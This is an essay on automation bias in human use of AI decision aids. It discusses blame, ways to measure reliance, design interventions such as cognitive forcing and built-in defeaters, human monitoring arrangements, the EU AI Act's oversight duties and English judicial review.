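Jovchevski and colleagues allow operators to follow a system's answer after reflecting on it critically, but object to deferring without such reflection. A radiologist who followed the preemptionist view that Lange examines might have little to offer the patient except the system's record. Tsai and Ku (2024) propose the principle of epistemic heed in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*. Under this principle, she would still reason for herself, so she could explain both the warning signs and why the system's answer outweighed them.

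The moral argument is stronger when the decision involves a judgement of value. A system might identify military vehicles almost perfectly without settling how many civilian deaths are acceptable in destroying one. The International Criminal Court's rules reflect this difference. Coco explains that a person can be convicted of causing clearly excessive civilian harm only if they personally judged the harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. An operator who approves a strike without considering the question has not made that judgement, however accurate the system is. Not considering it is a moral failure, even though it may protect the operator from conviction.

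Jovchevski and colleagues also claim that a fatal error is morally more troubling when a human defers to the machine than when a fully autonomous system makes the same error. One reason to agree is that the human operator is supposed to provide protection that the victim didn't get. But an operator who defers too often may still catch some errors, and people at risk from the weapon would have good reason to prefer that operator to none.

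### Carelessness, servility or circumstances

Some philosophers judge thinkers by their character as well as by single decisions. An *epistemic vice* is a disposition, attitude or way of thinking that makes someone a bad thinker. Meehan (2024), in *Epistemic Vices in a Non-Ideal World*, compares several accounts of what makes something an epistemic vice. *Obstructivists* hold that epistemic vices systematically get in the way of knowledge, while *motivationalists* hold that they come from bad motives. A nurse who means well but habitually accepts alerts unread could have a vice on the obstructivist account. On the motivationalist account, it would depend on whether the nurse cares about getting the answer right.

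The obvious candidate for the fault in weak automation bias is carelessness. In strong automation bias, it is *servility*, deferring too readily because one thinks too little of one's own abilities. Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik (2025), in *Talking and Thinking with AI*, warn that humility may lead people to defer to systems that outperform them, so they recommend vigilance as well. But their definition of humility includes appropriate confidence where one has knowledge. A radiologist who recognises her limits but disregards warning signs she knows to be sound is therefore not being too humble, because she fails to recognise her strengths.

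A vice has to be fairly stable, so somebody who is careless only on one badly designed console doesn't have a careless character. Studies have found automation bias in both experts and novices, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. But their results don't show whether character or circumstances are responsible, because a bias found in many people could still come from a common character trait.

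Skitka's flight simulator study gives better evidence. Students with the automated aid missed far more of the events that the aid did not announce than students without it. It is very unlikely that nearly all the careless students ended up in the group with the aid by chance, so most of the difference must come from the situation.

The students differed, however. On average they followed about 65% of the six false directives. If all students had been equally likely to follow any given directive, and each choice had been independent of the others, at most about 8% would have followed all six, but nearly a quarter did. Some may have been more careless or more servile than others, or they may have settled early into a way of using the aid and kept to it. Researchers cannot separate these possibilities from one session on one simulator; they would have to follow the same people across different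 machines and days.

Even a stable trait may not be the person's fault. Meehan separates responsibility for acquiring a vice from responsibility for failing to revise it. A pilot whose airline taught them to trust the alerts did not choose the habit, but we could blame them for keeping it after they learned what it leads to and had a real chance to change it. Meehan also argues that institutions can have vices, so we can criticise how an airline handles evidence even if none of its pilots is servile or careless.

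### Designers, commanders and employers

Moray and Inagaki's complaint that the word "complacency" blames operators for bad design also applies outside the laboratory. Aerossurance reports that British rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they examined, going back to 2005. They also found that in more than half of incidents, site conditions had changed from those the safety plan assumed. One incident can fit both descriptions, but calling it complacency directs attention to the workers rather than to whoever was supposed to update the plan. Aerossurance raises the possibility that investigators were using complacency as a "convenient label".

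A useful test of whether an operator is at fault is whether other competent people would have made the same mistake. Every pilot who received a false fire alert in one of Mosier's simulator studies shut the engine down. When everyone fails, replacing the person is unlikely to help, and it is better to examine the design of the alert. The operator may still be partly at fault, because a common practice can be unreasonable, as speeding sometimes is.

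The law has difficulty shifting blame from operators to their superiors. Under *command responsibility*, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. But if automation bias means that an operator lacked the required state of mind, the operator may have committed no crime, and Coco doubts that the commander could then be guilty under this doctrine. A minority of scholars reply that a prohibited act is enough, even if the subordinate was not culpable. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (2026) argues for applying command responsibility when militaries use AI to select targets. Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, instead proposes a new offence of negligently deploying autonomous weapons, which would cover the people who design, deploy and control them. Because the offence would be based on these people's own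 negligence, it would not require proof that an operator was guilty.

Employers can also cause deference directly, by making disagreement risky. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable at predicting people's future behaviour but preferred to use them anyway, because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Doctors face similar pressure to follow the prescription-risk software NarxCare. Those who depart from its recommendations may be flagged as "overprescribers", which can damage their reputations and even lose them their licences.

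A doctor who refuses a painkiller for this reason may look exactly like one with strong automation bias. Both have seen that the score is probably wrong, and both follow it. But the pressured doctor has weighed the evidence correctly and still believes the patient needs the drug. She relies on the score without trusting it, so she would prescribe if the penalty disappeared, whereas a doctor who overestimated the software would go on refusing. A bias is a fault in how somebody handles information, so Jovchevski and colleagues are right to exclude such cases, although a definition based only on behaviour would include them.

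The excluded cases are no less serious. The pressured doctor knowingly leaves a patient in pain, which may be worse than doing so by mistake, though the threat to her licence partly excuses her. Her view of the software is already correct, so changing her decision is up to the people who decide what happens to doctors who disagree with the score. If they keep the penalty in place long enough, she may become like the biased doctor, since someone who can never act on her doubts has little reason to keep forming them.

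## Standards for relying on automated systems

Telling a doctor to think more critically about a risk score will do little for her patients if she could lose her licence for disagreeing with it. She controls how carefully she reads a file, but designers control what the screen shows her, employers control her workload, and the law determines who is responsible for the result. Each needs a different standard, and a standard is of little use unless someone can check whether people meet it.

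### Measuring reliance

Researchers often define appropriate reliance on AI as following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Nobody can do that reliably without already knowing the answers. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people's decisions with the best that anyone could make if they had the same information and had to choose in each case between the person's own answer and the machine's.

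Suppose, as before, that 900 of every 1,000 loan applicants have ordinary incomes and 100 have irregular ones. A bank's software is right about 98.9% of the first group and 60% of the second. A loan officer is right about 80% of each group and makes errors independently of the software. They disagree about 186 ordinary applicants and 44 irregular ones, and the type of income is the only clue to which of them is right. Always following the software gets 950 applications right, and always following the officer gets 800 right. The *baseline* is the better of these two results, 950. The *benchmark* is 970, the number right when the bank follows the software on ordinary incomes and the officer on irregular ones.

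An officer who reaches the benchmark follows the software in 186 of the 230 disagreements, or 81%. But another officer could follow it just as often and choose the wrong cases, so Guo and colleagues calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do if they had to follow the software exactly as often as the real officer. The gap between that score and the benchmark is the *reliance loss*, caused by following the software too much or too little. The gap between that score and the officer's own is the *discrimination loss*, caused by failing to tell good advice from bad.

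| When the officer overrules the software | Disagreements in which they follow it | Right out of 1,000 | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In all 44 disagreements about irregular incomes | 81% | 970 | 0 | 0 |
| Never | 100% | 950 | 20 | 0 |
| In 44 disagreements chosen at random | 81% | 921 | 0 | 49 |
| In 11 about irregular incomes and 11 about ordinary ones | 90% | 945 | 10 | 15 |

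(Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 20, so that they can compare different experiments.)

The third officer follows the software as often as the first but gets the fewest applications right. The remedies also differ, since the officer who never overrules the software needs to learn that it can be wrong, while the one who overrules it at random needs to learn which kinds of applications it tends to get wrong.

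Simpler measures can also distinguish these officers. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes *relative AI reliance*, which is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the machine's right one, and *relative self-reliance*, which is how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the machine is wrong. The random officer scores 81% on the first and 19% on the second, while the best officer scores 94% and 80%. These scores need no benchmark, but they don't show that the best officer has no room for improvement.

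Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. They found that participants followed the AI too often but lost very little by doing so. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The size of that loss depends on how researchers estimate the benchmark, the performance of an ideal decision-maker. If every case in the data is different, the benchmark can in effect be set with hindsight about which source was right each time, which makes the ideal decision-maker look better than anyone could be. Guo and colleagues used this generous benchmark, but confirmed their conclusions with a stricter one that grouped similar cases.

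Their method also requires a record of what the person would have answered alone. It assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit a pathologist who settles on a figure halfway between her own and the machine's.

A later refinement measures how much useful information people's decisions leave out. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best result anyone could get from knowing those decisions alone, then how much the result improves when another piece of information is added. For the officer who never overrules the software, if half of the applicants in each group repay, adding only the type of income would not improve the result, because the software is more likely to be right than wrong even about irregular incomes. Adding only the officer's own first judgement would not help either,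 because the software is right in most disagreements. Adding both would correct the decisions on 20 more applications.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the value of an AI assistant depends on how useful its answers are when combined with the person's judgement. A bank might therefore do better with the less accurate of two programs if its officers can correct more of that program's mistakes.

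### What users can be asked to do

A user should check an answer when the expected benefit of checking outweighs the effort, and give it as much weight as the system's record in similar cases warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, so telling users this will probably not be enough. Expertise may not prevent it either. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

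Making people answer for their decisions seems to work better, at least in the laboratory. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, studied 181 students who were not pilots. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, didn't help. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, because instructing people to check doesn't give them much reason to do it.

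Accountability for accuracy is harder to arrange outside a laboratory. A bank can measure speed and defaults but not wrongful refusals, so it will tend to hold its loan officers accountable only for what it can measure. Accountability also had no significant effect on the professional pilots Mosier and colleagues studied in 1998.

A user can be at fault for a particular careless error even if people can't reliably avoid automation bias. Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. This principle doesn't excuse the error, because the user could have checked that answer, just as a typist can avoid any particular typing error without being able to avoid them all for a year. But nobody should expect users to catch every wrong answer, so employers should plan for some errors.

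The students in Skitka's experiment performed better when they were held accountable. That weakens the excuse that they were incapable of checking, though it also suggests that employers have to do something to get people to check.

Users have more control over their circumstances than over their attention. A tired driver can't decide to stay awake but can pull over. An operator who can't watch a gauge attentively for three hours can ask to change places after an hour, write down their own answer before looking at the machine's, or report that the workload leaves no time to check. A standard for users can reasonably require these steps, and it is fairly easy to see whether people take them.

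### Confidence displays and explanations

Designers should give users a practical way to tell good advice from bad. They can check whether a feature does this by testing people with and without it, on cases that include the system's mistakes, and seeing whether it reduces discrimination loss.

One such feature is a display of how confident the system is in each answer. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence, continually updated. Pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to change their response when it wasn't working.

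Such a display could improve the resolution of a loan officer's trust by showing which predictions are doubtful. But if the developers tested the software almost entirely on salaried people, the display might show an unjustified 95% confidence for a freelance musician and make over-trust worse.

Explanations do not always help people decide when to rely on an AI. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. Sources that people could check and examples that they could compare with their own case were more helpful. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

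An explanation of an automated system's output is useful if it makes checking the output quicker or more likely to catch an error. A list of the factors that most influenced a loan prediction may do neither, because the loan officer can't tell whether those factors should have mattered. A link to the payslip from which the software took the applicant's income lets the officer check that figure quickly and makes an error in it more likely to be caught.

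### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*, is to make people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think* by asking 199 people to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

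Some participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. For comparison, some saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI. The results for finding the right ingredient were as follows:

| Questions | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
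| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a good part of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, but didn't make them significantly more accurate overall. By subtraction, their accuracy when the AI was right seems to have fallen from about 72% to 67%, presumably because they rejected more good advice. If those effects stayed the same with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would raise overall accuracy by about one percentage point in cases where the AI was wrong and lower it by nearly five in cases where it was right. Designers should therefore reserve forcing for cases in which the AI is often wrong or its errors do much more harm than the user's own.

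The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately. A line giving the AI's confidence, which appeared only when the AI was unsure, made no significant difference. This display was much cruder than the one McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had.

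Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with people who don't. Forcing helped both groups find the ingredient when the AI was wrong. On the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only those who enjoy such work. Their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while the other group's rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

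Guo and colleagues' 2024 reanalysis of another experiment tests more directly whether answering first helps. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others saw it only after making their own. Those who answered first had less reliance loss, meaning they followed the AI at a more sensible rate, but slightly more discrimination loss, meaning they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

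Later studies of cognitive forcing have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people judged AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. Before giving a final judgement, some had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some to consider what would happen if an important step failed, and some to do both. None of these prompts significantly changed over-reliance compared with no prompt.

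Asking about assumptions gave the highest raw accuracy, but lower accuracy than no prompt once the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Neither figure supports a firm conclusion. The prompts also came after people had read the AI's draft, so the study tests reflection on advice more than independent judgement. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs also failed to reduce bias when 373 participants judged the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. According to *Who Does What?*, some work suggests that forcing can make automation bias worse.

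Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Interventions had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six, with some studies falling into more than one group. Most of the studies used novices, who may respond differently from professionals who know enough to catch an error once they stop to think.

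### Questions and built-in defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two ways of adding "epistemic friction", features that slow people down enough to make them think. One is a *Reflection Machine*, which asks users about their decision instead of giving them another answer. It might ask a radiologist who has accepted a system's classification of a nodule as "benign" how she accounts for its spiky edges.

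A specific question like this directs her to evidence she might have discounted, but she can learn to answer it without thinking. If the machine displays a question for every decision, she may soon type "considered and rejected" each time. To detect this, designers can check whether answers become shorter or more alike, and whether people ever change their decisions after a question.

The other proposal is to build defeaters into the system. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) argue in *Design for Operator Contestability* that designers have a duty to give operators the means to challenge a system's decisions. In loan software, an undercutting defeater might be a notice that the developers tested the software on few people with irregular incomes. A rebutting defeater might be a signed contract that makes repayment likely. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman add that operators need the authority and mental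 capacity to act on what they learn. For example, a notice doesn't help a loan officer whose manager punishes disagreement.

Built-in defeaters address discrimination loss more directly than a general warning because they appear where the advice is weak. If the notice about irregular incomes appeared for those 100 applicants in every 1,000, officers would have a good reason to read it. But if cautious designers added notices about old addresses, missing middle names and recent changes of job, 700 applicants might get a notice, and officers would have to read notices for seven times as many applicants to find the same mistakes.

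A defeater is also an automated cue, so people may take its absence to mean that nothing is wrong. The software can't display a contract if it has no way to record one. An officer who has learned to look for problems only when a notice appears may then miss the contract in the applicant's file. This would be an omission error caused by a device meant to prevent bias.

### When to keep a human monitor

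Institutions often guard against machine error by having someone approve each output. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argue that this may add little control, because people monitoring a reliable system tend to become complacent or too hesitant to overrule it. Except in special circumstances, Zerilli and his colleagues would not use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions unless it was significantly better than people at that kind of decision. They would rather divide the work between very capable systems and people than have a person watch a machine do everything.

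*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a different division of labour, in which nobody has to decide whether to trust advice. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without the AI's influence.

Berger and colleagues estimated how well this arrangement would work by recombining more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. It was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. When the AI correctly contradicted people's first answers, they switched only 34% of the time, whereas tie-breakers chose the right answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their correct answers 80% of the time, while tie-breakers chose correctly only 47% of the time. The arrangement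 still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

In these datasets, people followed the AI too little, so a campaign against over-reliance could have made them less accurate. The tie-breaks also add work, since they required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The people in the datasets didn't know that someone else might settle a disagreement. In a real office, people who knew this might put in less effort.

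The arrangement also doesn't suit every system. If the second officer is also right 80% of the time and makes independent errors, then on the bank's figures it would get 944 of 1,000 applications right, compared with 950 for the software alone. Most of the mistakes introduced by the tie-breakers would be on ordinary incomes, where they would often side with a colleague against much more accurate software.

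The bank could instead let the software decide ordinary applications and use the tie-break arrangement for irregular ones. It would then correctly decide about 890 of the 900 ordinary applications and 83 of the 100 irregular ones, a total of 973. That is slightly better than a single officer who always knows when to overrule the software. A second officer would have to look at only 44 applications.

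There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Under this plan, the software would still make about ten errors on ordinary applications, and those applicants would need someone with the time and authority to hear their appeals. The bank would also need people to keep checking a sample of ordinary decisions in case the software got worse. Both jobs would give people a definite task, unlike approving 900 answers that are nearly always correct.

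An institution that keeps a human monitor should test whether the monitor catches errors. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. A bank could add old applications with known outcomes and wrong predictions to an officer's queue. If the officer approved nearly all the wrong predictions, the bank would know that the approval step provided little protection and could redesign or remove it.

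Records can help too, if they contain more than a ticked box. Lumbroso proposes that every important decision should come with a statement of what would have changed it. An officer might write, "Refused, but would have approved with a contract lasting at least a year." A reviewer could then check whether the officer approved other applicants who had such contracts. People can invent a condition as easily as a reason, but a reviewer can catch some invented conditions this way.

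Lumbroso's evidence is mainly examples from his own projects, so it doesn't show that such records improve decisions. Employers should at least ask for the same explanation whether an officer agrees or disagrees with the software, so that agreeing isn't less work.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

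The article also prohibits acting on an identification made by some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. There are exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

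These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but a law amending the Act came into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. As the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

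Merely having heard of automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. The students whom Skitka taught about omission errors missed as many unannounced events as the others. A provider could put a warning in the manual and claim to have made overseers aware, but the article also requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. The natural way to test that is to give them some of the system's mistakes under realistic conditions and see how many they catch. The article doesn't set a maximum number of missed errors, so courts and regulators will have to decide how many are too many.

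### An official who follows the computer

In England, people can ask a court to decide whether a public body acted lawfully, a procedure called *judicial review*. It could cover a council official who follows a software recommendation to refuse someone a benefit, but it would not usually cover a private bank's loans. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, identify several existing principles that might apply to automation bias, although the courts had not yet used them that way at the time.

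An official who looked only at a risk score may have ignored something the law required them to consider, or breached their duty to find out the relevant facts. They may also have *fettered their discretion*, which means refusing in advance to exercise a judgement the law gave them. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a minister refused permission to extract gravel because another minister objected. The court ruled against him because he had in effect let his colleague make the decision. Someone could make the same complaint about an official who always does what a program recommends.

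Officials may follow a general policy as long as they remain willing to consider exceptions. This is closer to the total evidence view than to preemptionism, since the official can give the software great weight but must still listen to the applicant. If an official refused to listen, a court could still overturn the decision even if relying on the software made decisions more accurate. When Parliament has given a decision to a person, the court must determine whether that person made it, and it can't do so from the software's track record.

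Some of these cases would be fairly easy to prove. If the refusal letter shows that an official overlooked a medical report, the applicant can rely on the omission without showing that automation bias caused it. A claim that officials depend on a program is much harder to prove, because few will admit it. Kazim and Tomlinson think the evidence is more likely to come from patterns in decisions, but the government would have to collect detailed records and make them public.

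Even then, a high rate of agreement proves little. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, people may agree with an AI because they reached the same answer themselves. With the bank's figures, the best possible officer would agree with the software on about 956 of 1,000 applications, and an officer who never questioned it would agree on all 1,000. The difference is much clearer for applicants with irregular incomes, where the best officer would agree with the software 56% of the time and the unquestioning one every time. A court would need records detailed enough to separate these applicants from the rest.

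Agreement can also depend on whom the decision is about. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which a total of 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. They were no more likely to follow a prediction they thought came from an algorithm than one they thought came from a person. But in one experiment, they were more likely to follow a low score for a teacher with a traditionally Moroccan name. The overall agreement rate could still look reasonable in such a case, so a court or auditor would have to compare how often officials followed the same score for different groups.
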